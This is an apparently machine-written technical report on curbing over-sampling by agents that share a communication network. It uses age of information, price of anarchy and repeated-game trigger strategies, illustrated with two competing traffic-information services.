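# Curbing over-sampling on a shared network without payments: the design of cooperation in repeated games

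## Over-sampling on a shared network and why repetition can curb it

Over-sampling occurs when users of a shared communication network each collect and send fresh data more often than is good for the group. Each user wants recent data, but its transmissions take up capacity the others need, and it has no reason of its own to consider the delay this causes them. A price on transmissions would normally solve this problem. If nobody can charge one, a designer can still make use of repetition, because the same users share the network day after day and each has something to lose later by sampling too often now.

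Suppose two traffic-information services cover the same city. Each pays drivers for reports of jams, ice and accidents, and sends those reports to its customers through the same internet provider's network. A service that buys more reports has a fresher map, but it also spends more, and its reports interfere with its rival's. Hao and Duan (2019) model this situation in *Regulating Competition in Age of Information under Network Externalities*. Their examples are the navigation app Waze, which rewards drivers for reports from the road, and CrowdSpark, which pays professional and citizen journalists for news, though the paper contains no measurements from either company. The payments matter because, as Wang and Duan (2020) point out in *Dynamic Pricing and Mean Field Analysis for Controlling Age of Information*, contributors may not take on the burden of sensing and sending data without compensation.

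Papers on the subject call the competing parties platforms, sources, users or players. This report uses *agent* for all of them. An agent's sampling rate, λ, is the number of updates it collects and sends per unit of time, and its sampling cost, c, is its cost per update. The network's capacity, μ, is the number of updates it can deliver per unit of time.

### Age of information

The age of information is the time since the newest delivered update was generated. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of the field, describe its graph as a sawtooth. Age climbs by one minute per minute while nothing arrives, then drops when an update comes in. It does not drop to zero, because the update has itself aged on the way. A morning at one of the traffic services might go like this:

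| Time | Event | Age of the service's newest delivered report |
|---|---|---|
| 8:02 | The 8:00 report arrives | 2 minutes |
| 8:06 | The 8:05 report arrives | falls from 6 minutes to 1 |
| 8:08 | A driver files a report and the service sends it | 3 minutes |
| 8:09 | The rival's report displaces it in the network | 4 minutes |
| 8:13 | The 8:12 report arrives | falls from 8 minutes to 1 |

The map was once eight minutes out of date, although every delivered report arrived within two minutes of being sent. Age depends on the gaps between deliveries as well as on travel time. If the 8:08 report had got through, the age just before 8:13 would have been five minutes.

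The network's rule for updates that arrive while the line is busy determines whether a rival's report delays an update or destroys it. On a first-come-first-served network, the new update waits, so a burst of reports from one service delays the other's. Sending faster can then increase age even for an agent with the whole network to itself. In the standard single-queue model that Yates and colleagues review, age is lowest when the line is busy only about 53 per cent of the time. Above that level, longer waits in the queue increase age.

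Yates and Kaul (2016), in *The Age of Information*, also analyse last-come-first-served networks, including one that discards the update in transit whenever a new one arrives, no matter who sent either. For a single user this rule is sensible, because the newer report makes the older one pointless. With two users, an ice warning from one service can displace a jam report from the other, whose customers get no newer report in its place.

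Hao and Duan use the displacement rule as a simplification, but they note that the same conflict arises on a first-come-first-served network, where the algebra is harder. Under their assumptions, an update gets through only if no newer one enters the network before its transmission ends. If two agents with c = 1 each send one update per unit of time and μ = 1, only a third of all updates get through. Each agent adds age to the other's data. Economists call this a *negative externality*, meaning harm that one party's choice does to others and that the party itself does not bear.

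### Why each agent samples too much

Each agent in Hao and Duan's model tries to minimize the sum of its average age and its spending on updates. Each update costs c = 1, so one more update per unit of time adds as much to the sum as one more unit of average age. The table gives this sum for agents A and B when each can choose a sampling rate of 1 or 1.618.

| | B samples at 1 | B samples at 1.618 |
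|---|---|---|
| **A samples at 1** | A 4.00, B 4.00 | A 4.62, B 3.85 |
| **A samples at 1.618** | A 3.85, B 4.62 | A 4.24, B 4.24 |

(The figures come from putting c = 1 and μ = 1 into Hao and Duan's cost formula. They are an illustration and not a result from the paper, so anyone who wants to rely on them should recompute them.)

When both agents sample at rate 1, each has a cost of 4.00. If A raises its rate to 1.618, its update cost rises by 0.62 but its average age falls by 0.76, so its total cost falls. B's average age rises by 0.62, but A's cost doesn't include that increase. B has the same incentive, and once A has moved, B's cost is 4.62 if it stays at 1 and 4.24 if it follows. Both agents therefore end up at 1.618, each with a cost of 4.24 instead of 4.00.

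This is a *one-round game*, in which the agents choose their rates once, at the same time. The pair of rates at the bottom right is the *selfish equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can lower its cost by changing only its own rate. The pair at the top left is the *joint optimum*, which minimises the sum of the two costs. Over-sampling means sampling at a higher rate than in the joint optimum.

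The table has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, which *Repeated Games* (Ozdaglar, 2010), a lecture for engineers, presents as the standard game for studying why people defect when they could cooperate. Unlike a prisoner, who has two options, an agent can pick any rate, and its best rate rises with its rival's. The best reply to a rate of 1 is about 1.41, the best reply to 1.41 is about 1.55, and the best reply to 1.55 is about 1.60. The increases keep shrinking, and the rates converge to 1.618, where each agent's rate is the best reply to the other's.

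In this example, the data are slightly fresher at the selfish equilibrium than at the joint optimum, with an average age of 2.62 at each agent instead of 3. The loss comes from the extra sampling cost. Each agent samples 62 per cent more often but gets only about 15 per cent more updates delivered, because the extra updates mostly prevent one another from being delivered. The loss is modest here, but Hao and Duan prove that it has no upper limit as one agent's sampling cost approaches zero.

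Sharing a network doesn't always lead agents to over-sample. Catania, Buratto and Perin (2025), in *Static and Repeated Cooperative Games for the Optimization of the AoI*, study two sensors that watch the same physical process, so an update from either one refreshes the server for both. If one sensor transmits, the other does best to stay silent and save its energy, so each is tempted to send too little. Agents over-sample only when each cares about its own data and gets no benefit from the other's.

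### Why not simply charge for updates

The standard remedy for an externality is to charge for it. Hao and Duan derive the charge that would bring selfish agents to the joint optimum. For each update, an agent pays for the extra age that the update causes everyone else. In the two-agent example, the charge is 1 per update, which doubles the cost of an update and would lead each agent to choose a rate of 1.

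They set this option aside because content platforms already have flat contracts with the internet provider, and they write that adding a charge by usage would be "intrusive and difficult to implement in practice". This judgement about business arrangements won't hold everywhere. A provider that can meter each agent's updates and rewrite its contracts has a simpler remedy than repeated play. To set the right charge, though, it would still need to know the rates at the joint optimum, which depend on every agent's sampling cost.

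Even without charges, Hao and Duan expect the provider, or some other planner, to recommend sampling rates to the agents based on their past behavior. The planner cannot bill agents who ignore the recommendation, so anything that deters them has to come from how the other agents sample later.

### What repetition changes

In a *repeated game* the same agents play the one-round game over and over. Hao and Duan make each round long enough for the average ages to settle, so that an agent can learn from its own data how much the others have been sending. Repetition changes behaviour only if future sampling rates depend on past ones. If two agents sample at 1.618 in every round, whatever has happened before, each is still doing the best it can against the other.

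A *trigger strategy* creates that dependence. The agents start at *agreed rates* (1 each in the example) and keep to them until someone is caught exceeding them. A punishment then begins. Under the harshest simple version, the *grim trigger*, both agents switch to the selfish equilibrium for ever.

Under this threat, a breach at a sampling rate of 1.618 saves A 0.15 in that round but raises its cost in every later round by 0.24, from 4.00 to 4.24. Whether the threat works depends on how much A cares about later rounds. This is measured by the *discount factor*, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives the next round relative to the present one. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare lists several reasons for a weight below 1, including impatience and the chance that the game will end. A traffic service that may lose its funding next year has a low δ even if its managers are patient.

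With δ = 0.5, the next round counts for a half, the one after for a quarter, and so on, so that all later rounds together weigh as much as the present one. A compares a gain of 0.15 with a loss of 0.24 and keeps to the agreed rate. With δ = 0.2, all later rounds together weigh only a quarter as much as the present one. The loss shrinks to 0.06, and A breaks the agreement. Somewhere between lies the *patience threshold*, the smallest discount factor at which keeping to the agreed rate is the better choice. (An agent free to pick any rate would cheat at about 1.41 instead of 1.618 and save slightly more, which doesn't change the verdict in either case.)

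A threat deters only if the agents would carry it out. Suppose B threatened to answer any breach by sampling at a rate of 10 forever. B's update cost alone would then be 10 per round. After a breach, B would be better off dropping the threat, and A, knowing this, could ignore it. Returning to the selfish equilibrium, by contrast, is a credible threat. If A samples at 1.618 from then on, B's best rate is also 1.618, so B punishes A by acting in its own interest. A set of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it remains in each agent's interest after every possible history, including those in which an agent has cheated. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state in their course slides, *Discounted Repeated Games*, that playing a one-round equilibrium in every round is always subgame-perfect.

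The agents must also not know when the game will end. If both knew that round 100 was the last, neither would have anything to lose in that round, so both would over-sample. Good behaviour in round 99 would then earn no reward, so both would over-sample there too, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning holds whenever the one-round game has a single equilibrium, as it does here. Hao and Duan therefore assume infinitely many rounds. An uncertain ending works equally well if another round is always likely enough. In the two-sensor game of Catania and colleagues, by contrast, the number of time slots is fixed and the sensors play a one-round equilibrium in each slot, so the threat of future punishment does not restrain them.

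### Where the problem comes from

Yates and Kaul had already studied selfish sources in a single round. They found that on a last-come-first-served network each source can lower its own age by sending faster, whatever the others do, so in equilibrium every source sends as fast as it physically can. They noted that this could be a bad outcome if sending costs the sources something, but did not pursue the question.

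Hao and Duan added that cost and the repeated-game remedy to the model. They presented parts of the work at ACM MobiHoc in 2019 and published the extended version, *Regulating Competition in Age of Information Under Network Externalities* (Hao and Duan, 2020), in the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Communications* that April. They describe it as, to their knowledge, the first study of platforms competing over age of information. Given the earlier analysis, it is safer to call it the first to combine sampling costs with a remedy that needs no payments. A talk from the same period, *Economics of Age of Information (AoI) Management under Network Externalities* (Hao, 2019), contrasts the approach with earlier repeated-game schemes, which needed agents to know one another's costs and to be sufficiently patient. Hao and Duan aimed to handle a hidden cost and any discount factor. They ask impatient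 agents for less restraint, so the result can fall well short of the joint optimum.

The tools are older and come from economics. Globes' *Prof. Robert Aumann of Hebrew University shares Nobel Prize for Economics*, a newspaper report on the 2005 award, quotes the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which credited Aumann with the first full formal analysis of infinitely repeated games. According to the Academy, people who will deal with each other for a long time can often sustain cooperation that would fail in a single meeting. Aumann's prize lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), is about armed conflict, but its reasoning about present gains and future losses also applies to traffic reports.

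A designer who wants to use repetition to curb over-sampling should first measure how much selfish sampling harms the group, since a small loss may not justify any mechanism. The designer should then check whether the agents are patient enough for the threat of punishment to deter them, and after that choose a punishment and a way to detect breaches. Agents with unequal costs need individual sampling rates, and if agents can hide their costs, the rules must ensure that they gain nothing by doing so.

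## Measuring what selfish sampling costs

A mechanism can reduce the agents' total cost by at most the difference between the total when each agent picks its own sampling rate and the total at the joint optimum. Computing this difference requires a formula for how one agent's average age depends on every agent's sampling rate.

### From sampling rates to costs

Hao and Duan assume that agent i's updates enter the network as a *Poisson process*, at random moments with a fixed average rate λᵢ. The time since the last update doesn't help predict when the next one will come. This fits a large crowd of drivers who file reports independently reasonably well. The agent adjusts the average rate through the reward it offers them. Transmission times are also random, with an average of 1/μ. As before, a new update from any agent replaces the one in transit.

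Under these assumptions, agent i's cost is

costᵢ = (1/λᵢ)(1 + λ₋ᵢ/μ) + 1/μ + cᵢλᵢ

where λ₋ᵢ is the total rate of all the other agents. Everything before cᵢλᵢ is average age, and that part comes from Yates and Kaul. They derive it in several ways, one of which uses a device they call fake updates and is short enough to give here.

Agent i's *current age* is the age its customers see now, and its *pending age* is the age they would see if the network finished its present transmission at this instant. Their long-run averages are D and P. We treat an idle line as resending the last delivered update, which changes nothing. Both ages grow by one per unit of time. Transmissions finish at rate μ, and each one brings the current age down to the pending age, an average drop of D − P. In the long run, growth and drops balance, so μ(D − P) = 1, which gives D = P + 1/μ.

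Agent i sends updates at rate λᵢ, and each one resets the pending age to zero, removing P on average. Rivals send updates at rate λ₋ᵢ, and each one destroys whatever agent i had in transit. The pending age then jumps back up to the current age, which adds D − P = 1/μ on average. Balance now requires λᵢP = 1 + λ₋ᵢ/μ. Dividing by λᵢ gives P, and adding 1/μ gives the average age in the formula.

The term 1/μ is the average transmission time, which no choice of sampling rate can reduce, and 1/λᵢ is the average time since agent i last sampled. The ratio λ₋ᵢ/μ is the number of updates the other agents send during an average transmission. It multiplies 1/λᵢ because an agent that samples rarely takes longer to replace a lost update.

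The last term, cᵢλᵢ, is spending. Since the formula adds spending to age, cᵢ has to convert spending into units of age. If a report costs a traffic service 10 cents, and the service would pay 10 cents a minute to have its map one minute fresher on average, then c = 1.

### Selfish rates and jointly optimal rates

An agent that chooses alone treats λ₋ᵢ as fixed. Raising λᵢ by a small amount lowers its age at the rate (1/λᵢ²)(1 + λ₋ᵢ/μ) and raises its spending at the rate cᵢ. It stops where the two are equal, so at the selfish equilibrium every agent satisfies

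cᵢ = (1/λᵢ²)(1 + λ₋ᵢ/μ)

A planner who wants the lowest total must also count what λᵢ does to everyone else. In another agent j's cost, λᵢ appears only as part of λ₋ⱼ/(λⱼμ), so each extra unit of λᵢ adds 1/(λⱼμ) to j's age. Write hᵢ for the sum of these additions over all the other agents. The condition for the joint optimum is then

cᵢ + hᵢ = (1/λᵢ²)(1 + λ₋ᵢ/μ)

The two conditions differ only by hᵢ, the harm that one more update from agent i does to the others. The harm is greatest when the others sample slowly.

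Solving each condition for λᵢ gives a formula for agent i's rate. For the selfish equilibrium, λᵢ is the square root of (1 + λ₋ᵢ/μ)/cᵢ, and for the joint optimum, cᵢ + hᵢ replaces cᵢ. Either set of rates can be computed by starting from any positive rates and repeatedly applying the formula to every agent until the rates stop changing. Each formula leads to a single solution, and Hao and Duan prove uniqueness by induction on the number of agents.

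The recipes also show why selfish agents always over-sample. If the selfish recipe starts at the joint optimum, leaving out hᵢ raises every agent's rate, and the rates can then only climb to the selfish equilibrium, as they did from 1 to 1.618 with two agents. By the same reasoning, an agent's selfish rate falls when capacity grows or when any agent's sampling cost rises, including a rival's.

A designer rarely knows the agents' costs at the start. But if the agents are already at the selfish equilibrium, anyone who knows μ and can see their rates can compute each cᵢ from the selfish condition. For example, two agents that each sample at 1.618 on a network with μ = 1 must have c = 2.618/1.618² = 1. This method is reliable only until the agents learn how their rates will be used, because an agent may then sample at a misleading rate to hide its cost.

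### Two agents, then ten

When all N agents have the same cost c and sample at the same rate λ, the formula simplifies to 1/λ + N/μ + cλ for each of them. The middle term does not depend on λ because each agent still gets 1/N of the deliveries when they all speed up together. The best common rate therefore balances only the gap between an agent's own samples, 1/λ, against its sampling cost, cλ. That rate is 1/√c, the same rate an agent would choose if it had the network to itself. With c = 1, the best rate is 1 whether there are two agents or ten.

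The selfish rate depends on N. For c = 1 and μ = 1, the equilibrium condition becomes λ² = 1 + (N − 1)λ, which gives λ = 1.618 for two agents and λ = 9.110 for ten.

| | Rate | Average age | Spending | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two agents, joint optimum** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Two agents, selfish equilibrium** | 1.618 | 2.618 | 1.618 | 4.236 |
| **Ten agents, joint optimum** | 1 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
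| **Ten agents, selfish equilibrium** | 9.110 | 10.110 | 9.110 | 19.220 |

(These figures, and the other worked figures below where no paper is named, are plain arithmetic from the formulas. Recompute them before relying on them.)

Selfish sampling adds about 6 per cent to costs with two agents, which many designers would accept, but 60 per cent with ten. In the ten-agent case, each agent samples nine times as often as it should and gets data only about 8 per cent fresher in return.

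### What the corrective charge would do

Charging each agent the harm term hᵢ per update, computed at the jointly optimal rates, would correct the over-sampling. When an agent pays cᵢ + hᵢ per update, the condition for minimising its own cost is the same as the planner's. In the example, the charge rises from 1 per update with two agents to 9 with ten.

Besides the obstacle of flat contracts, the charge has the drawback of taking more from equal agents than it saves them, whatever their number. With two agents, each would have a cost of 4 and pay 1 in charges, for a total of 5, compared with a cost of 4.236 without any intervention. With ten agents, the corresponding figures are 21 and 19.22. The agents benefit only if the provider returns the money in a form that doesn't depend on how much each one samples. A scheme without payments leaves the saving with the agents, which should make it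 easier to get them to sign up.

Adding capacity is the other obvious remedy. Doubling μ from 1 to 2 lowers the selfish cost of two agents from 4.236 to 3.06 each, below the 4 that perfect cooperation achieves on the original network. With ten agents, the selfish cost drops to 9.92, compared with 12 under perfect cooperation at the original capacity. The model does not include the price of capacity, so these results do not settle what a provider should do, but a designer should find out that price before building a punishment scheme.

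### Equal agents: the loss has a ceiling

How bad can it get? The usual yardstick is the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of total cost at the selfish equilibrium to total cost at the joint optimum, taken at the worst possible values of the costs and the capacity. For equal agents the ratio has a closed form:

ratio = [N + √((N − 1)² + 4cμ²)] / [N + 2√(cμ²)]

Only the number of agents and the product cμ² matter. The product is an agent's sampling cost when time is measured in units of the average transmission time.

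| | cμ² = 100 | cμ² = 1 | cμ² = 0.01 | Limit as cμ² approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 agents** | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| **10 agents** | 1.06 | 1.60 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| **100 agents** | 1.68 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The ratio rises as the cost of an update falls or capacity gets scarcer, but it never exceeds 2 − 1/N. *A Resource Sharing Game for the Freshness of Status Updates*, a 2021 workshop paper by Miguélez, Doncel and Ayesta, gives this bound. In their model, sources share the same kind of network and pay in proportion to the load they put on it. Because the paper counts that payment as a cost to the group, the algebra is the same as for a sampling cost.

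The ceiling is easiest to understand when the cost per update is close to zero. At the joint optimum, each agent's update cost is then also close to zero, and its average age is close to N/μ. Selfish agents have the same average age, but each has an update cost of about (N − 1)/μ. Halving the cost per update doesn't reduce this amount, because each agent then updates twice as often. The total cost per agent is therefore about (2N − 1)/μ instead of N/μ, a ratio of 2 − 1/N.

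In a corollary on equal agents, Hao and Duan misstate the total cost at the joint optimum as 2N√c + 2N/μ. The last term should be N²/μ, because each of the N agents contributes N/μ. The two terms are equal only when N = 2. For ten agents with c = 1 and μ = 1, the printed formula gives a total of 40 instead of 120. Using the faulty term in both the selfish and the optimal totals gives a ratio of 2.8, well above the ceiling of 1.9. The corollary still holds, since the faulty term does not depend on the sampling rates and drops out of the proof.

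### Unequal agents: no ceiling

The price of anarchy has no upper limit once the agents' sampling costs can differ. Hao and Duan prove this by letting agent A's sampling cost shrink towards zero while agent B's stays fixed. A's selfish rate is the square root of (1 + λ_B/μ)/c_A, so it grows without limit. B's best reply rises with A's rate, so B's rate also grows without limit. Because B's cost per update is fixed, B's total sampling cost goes to infinity. At the joint optimum, all the rates and the total cost stay finite, so the ratio of the selfish total cost to the optimal one is infinite.

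The proof says nothing about how quickly this happens. With B's cost fixed at 1 and μ = 1, the numbers are:

| A's cost per update | A's selfish rate | B's selfish rate | A's total cost | B's total cost | Both together at the joint optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 8.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 24.6 | 5.06 | 1.49 | 11.1 | 6.75 | 1.87 |
| 0.0001 | 479 | 21.9 | 1.10 | 44.8 | 6.73 | 6.82 |
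| 0.000001 | 10,067 | 100 | 1.02 | 202 | 6.73 | 30.1 |

The loss grows slowly. B's rate grows roughly with the cube root of 1/c_A, so c_A has to fall by a factor of a thousand to make the loss ten times worse. The bottom row also requires an agent that sends ten thousand updates in the time the network needs to deliver one. Real agents reach some limit on their equipment or their crowd long before that, and any such limit keeps the ratio finite. The infinite ratio is best read as a warning that no safe general bound exists, so a designer should compute the ratio for the agents actually on the network.

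Equal agents lose at most a factor of two, even when their update costs are close to zero. Larger losses occur when an agent with low update costs provokes one with high update costs.

The loss from selfish sampling also falls almost entirely on B. When A's updates cost 0.01 each, A's total cost is 1.49 at the selfish equilibrium and 2.35 at the joint optimum. A is therefore better off at the selfish equilibrium, and a threat to return to it will not hold A to the jointly optimal rate. A corrective charge would have to be severe here as well, at 0.76 per update for A, or 76 times what the update costs A to collect.

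Miguélez and colleagues also find that the ratio has no upper limit when all sources face the same payment rule but some sources' updates take longer to transmit. Since sources pay in proportion to load, those with slower transmissions pay more for each update. Unequal speeds therefore create unequal costs per update, as with A and B. In their numerical experiments, the ratio grew as they widened the range of speeds.

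### How far the result carries to other networks

All of these figures depend on the rule that a new update replaces the one in transit. On a first-come-first-served network, queueing delay gives agents a reason to send less often, even if there is no penalty for sending updates. Yates and Kaul calculate that two selfish sources each use about 34 per cent of the capacity there. Under the age formula in *Strategic Age of Information Under Different Correlation of Sources* (Crosara and Badia, 2025), the joint optimum is about 30 per cent each, and selfishness makes the data only about 3 per cent staler.

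With more than two sources, though, Yates and Kaul find that the rates fail to settle if all the sources keep adjusting to one another at the same time. This is a problem for a punishment that works by returning to the selfish equilibrium, because the agents must be able to find it.

The loss is larger in a more realistic setting. Badia, Castagno and colleagues (2025), in *Server Selection and Inference Rate Optimization in AoI-Driven Distributed Systems*, model 30 vehicles that send camera images to one of two servers for interpretation, a slow one nearby and a faster one 15 milliseconds away. Each vehicle picks a server and a sending rate, and cares only about age. When the vehicles make both choices selfishly, the average age is 15 to 20 per cent above the best achievable, and the servers are busy 90 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 80 per cent at the optimum. If somebody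 controls the sending rates and leaves the choice of server to the vehicles, the excess falls to about 10 per cent or less. So there is something to gain from controlling rates alone, although nothing like the infinite ratio would suggest. (The comparison is loose, because these vehicles have no sampling cost, and sampling costs account for all of the loss in the two-agent example.)

The results change when one agent's update is useful to another. Crosara and Badia give each update some chance of refreshing the other source's data as well. With no overlap, the selfish rates are above the optimal ones, and the gap shrinks as the overlap grows. If only source 1's updates are useful to both, a planner would stop source 2 from sending once that chance exceeds about 60 per cent, and would have source 1 send more than it would for its own benefit. Without a planner, source 2 keeps sending and source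 1 doesn't send the extra updates, so source 2 samples too much and source 1 too little.

Sources that all report on the same thing tend to send too little, like the two sensors in Catania and colleagues' study. *Intrinsic Price of Anarchy of Age of Information for Converging Sources* (Badia, 2025) studies any number of sensors that share a single age of information, where each sensor bears the cost of its own transmissions. When the cost of sending, c, is above 1 (with μ = 1), the selfish sensors' combined rate is 1/√c regardless of how many there are, so adding sensors doesn't make the data fresher.

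For very many sensors, Badia puts the price of anarchy at 1 + √c if the sensors may send as fast as they like. The paper also considers capping their combined rate at the network's capacity, and the ratio then tends to half as much. With c = 4, for instance, it is 1.5 instead of 3. There is a loss in both cases, but an agreement to send less would make it worse, so a designer should check whose data each update refreshes before deciding whether to raise or lower the rates.

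Poor timing can also cause losses, even when every source's rate is fixed. *Harsanyi's Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Sources Minimizing Age of Information* (Ðokanović, Munari and Badia) studies sources that may each send just one update in a given period and must choose when to send it. Sources that cannot coordinate sometimes pick the same moment and leave another one empty. With three sources, the average age is already almost 1.5 times what it would be with perfect timing, and the ratio increases with the number of sources.

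### What the model leaves out

A provider might prefer to change the network's rule instead of the agents' behaviour. Yates and Kaul analyse a gentler rule under which a new update replaces a waiting one but lets the current transmission finish. For two agents that each sample at rate 1 with μ = 1, their formula gives an average age of about 3.37, compared with 3 under full displacement, so this rule does worse here. They do not examine rules that distinguish between sources, such as one that lets an update displace only its own sender's older data. Under such a rule, an ice warning could no longer displace a rival's jam report, and the harm term would have to be recalculated.

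In the model, the costs, the capacity and the value of fresh data are the same in every round, but fresh data is worth far more to a real traffic service at eight in the morning than at three at night. A designer could treat rush hour and night as separate games, each with its own agreed rates, but a service that gains little at night and a lot at rush hour will consider both together when it decides whether to cheat.

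The set of agents is also fixed. Suppose a third traffic service with c = 1 joins the first two. The best common rate is still 1, and each agent's cost at that rate rises from 4 to 5. At the selfish equilibrium, the rate rises to 2.41 and the cost to 5.83. Equal agents can therefore keep their agreed rate when a new agent arrives, although the punishment that enforces it changes. Agents with unequal costs generally have to recalculate every rate. Departures cause a different problem, because an agent that expects to leave soon has a low discount factor.

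## Working out how patient the agents must be

Repetition restrains an agent only if the agent cares enough about later rounds. General theorems show that the threat of punishment works when agents are patient enough, but a designer has to use the cost formula to calculate how patient they must be on a particular network.

### The folk theorems

Economists call these results *folk theorems* because game theorists knew the original one in the 1950s, before anyone published it. That version allowed threats that nobody would want to carry out. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) instead uses a credible threat, a permanent return to the selfish equilibrium. If the discount factor δ is close enough to 1, this threat can sustain, as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any sampling rates that give every agent a lower cost than the selfish equilibrium does.

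An agent that cheats gains a limited amount in one round and then loses a fixed amount in every later round. All later rounds together weigh δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one, which is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. The total loss therefore outweighs the gain once δ is high enough, however small the loss per round.

Friedman's theorem applies to the joint optimum in the running example because each agent's cost there is 4.00, compared with 4.24 at the selfish equilibrium. It does not apply when an agent is better off at the selfish equilibrium, like the agent with a very low update cost in the previous section.

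Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger theorem with a harsher threat. An agent's *minmax cost* is the highest cost the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Suppose agent B can send at most 10 updates per unit of time. If B does so, A's best reply is a rate of 3.32, and A's cost is 7.63. That is A's minmax cost. With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin show that any feasible outcome in which each does better than its minmax level can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough. (Their games have a finite number of options, so the theorem applies to agents that choose from a list of rates.)

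This threat also hurts the punisher. If both agents sample at 10, each has a cost of 12.1 per round, and neither would keep that up forever. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, both players therefore punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. A player that stops punishing early restarts the count, so it does better to complete the punishment.

With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to minmax everyone else at once. The others then punish only the cheat, and afterwards receive a slightly better outcome as a reward. This requires that the players' payoffs can vary separately. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a three-player game in which all three always receive the same payoff, and there the theorem fails however patient the players are. Sampling agents don't have this problem, because letting one sample a little faster than the joint optimum lowers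 its cost and raises the others'.

The theorems leave a lot open for a designer because they allow far too many equilibria. If both agents sample at 3 in every round, each has a cost of 5.33, which is worse than having no agreement. But 5.33 is below 7.63, so very patient agents could be stuck there, each deterred from sampling less by how the other would respond. Selfish sampling in every round also remains an equilibrium at every δ. The theorems give no reason to expect the joint optimum over either of these outcomes.

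The folk theorems establish that some δ below 1 is high enough, but they don't identify it or guarantee anything at a particular δ. The set of equilibria can change abruptly as δ rises. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium below δ = 0.5 is to defect in every round, and permanent cooperation becomes possible at exactly 0.5.

### The patience threshold under grim trigger

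Under the grim trigger, an agent that means to cheat should do it in the first round, when the gain isn't discounted. It then has the cheating cost once and the selfish cost in every later round. If it keeps to the agreement, it has the agreed cost in every round. Keeping to it is at least as good if

agreed cost/(1 − δ) ≤ cheating cost + selfish cost × δ/(1 − δ)

Hao and Duan solve this condition for δ, which gives the patience threshold:

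threshold = (agreed cost − cheating cost)/(selfish cost − cheating cost)

An agent's threshold is what it gains by cheating now, divided by the sum of that gain and what it would lose in any one later round. If the gain and the loss per round are equal, the threshold is one half.

In the running example, the agreed rate is 1 and the agreed cost is 4. An agent whose rival samples at 1 does best to cheat at a rate of √2, or 1.414, which lowers its cost to 3.828, a gain of 0.172. After that, its cost is 4.236 per round, a loss of 0.236. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 0.172/0.408, or 0.42.

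The same steps work for any number of equal agents (here with c = 1 and μ = 1):

| Number of agents | Best rate for a cheat | Gain from cheating | Loss in each later round | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.53 | 2.47 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.68 | 7.22 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 10 | 81 | 97 | 0.46 |

(As before, worked figures need recomputing before use.)

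As the number of agents grows, the patience threshold approaches 0.5, so a larger group does not need much more patience. The gain from cheating grows quickly, because a lone cheat among restrained agents gets far more of its updates through, but the selfish equilibrium gets worse at almost the same pace. With very many agents, a cheat escapes nearly all of its agreed cost for one round, then incurs nearly double that cost in every later round. The one-round gain is about equal to the loss in each later round, which gives the limit of 0.5.

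Changing the sampling cost or the capacity has little effect on the threshold either. For equal agents, the threshold depends only on √(cμ²)/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. It is lowest, at 0.38, when this quantity is about a quarter, and rises towards 0.5 without reaching it as the quantity moves away from that value in either direction. So if equal agents give the next round at least half the weight of the present one, the grim trigger can hold them to the joint optimum whatever c, μ and N are. Agents with unequal costs have unequal thresholds, which can be much higher.

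Each agent compares the threshold with its own δ. If even one agent's δ is below it, that agent cheats and the agreement ends for everybody, so the least patient agent's δ must meet the threshold.

### What the discount factor stands for

In a model δ is one number, but in practice it depends on several things. One is ordinary time preference, such as the return a firm could earn on money it saves today. For a firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a cost of 1 next year counts as 0.91 today.

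δ also depends on the chance that the interaction continues. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a traffic service closes or moves to another network. A loss that it will suffer only if it is still there next year counts for 0.8 of its full size. Together with the 10 per cent discount, this gives δ = 0.73 for rounds of a year. Experimenters can't make people wait years in a laboratory, so they end the game after each round with probability 1 − δ. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that this is equivalent to discounting for risk-neutral players. The threshold of 0.42 is modest by this measure, since a game that continues with that probability after each round lasts 1.7 rounds on average.

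The length of a round also matters. The service with δ = 0.73 for rounds of a year has δ = 0.97 for rounds of a month, and it would pass the threshold of 0.42 even if each round lasted two and a half years. The patience required depends on how long an agent can cheat before the others respond. If they need three rounds to notice, δ³ must reach 0.42, which raises the threshold for δ to 0.75. Shorter rounds make agents effectively more patient, but each round must be long enough for them to measure one another's rates.

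Most established firms should therefore pass easily. The doubtful cases are agents close to leaving.

A final date that everyone knows is worse for cooperation than a high chance of ending. If all the agents' contracts with the provider expire on the same day and nobody expects a renewal, the backward reasoning from the first section applies. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, study when players can still restrain one another before a known last round. In one of their examples, a player gives up a gain of 1 in the first of two rounds because taking it would mean losing 2 in the second. This works because the one-round game has a good and a bad equilibrium, and which one is played in the last round can depend on what happened in the first. The one-round sampling game has only one equilibrium, so the agents can't punish over-sampling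 by switching to a worse one in the last round.

Fudenberg and Maskin showed that agents can cooperate even in a game of known length if they are slightly unsure of one another. Suppose each agent has a small chance of being a type that automatically keeps to the agreement as long as everyone else has, and otherwise samples selfishly. An ordinary agent could then lose by cheating early, because the others might be of this type. If the game is long enough, even ordinary agents keep to the agreement until fairly near the end. Open-ended contracts would still be safer than relying on this uncertainty.

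### When nobody knows δ exactly

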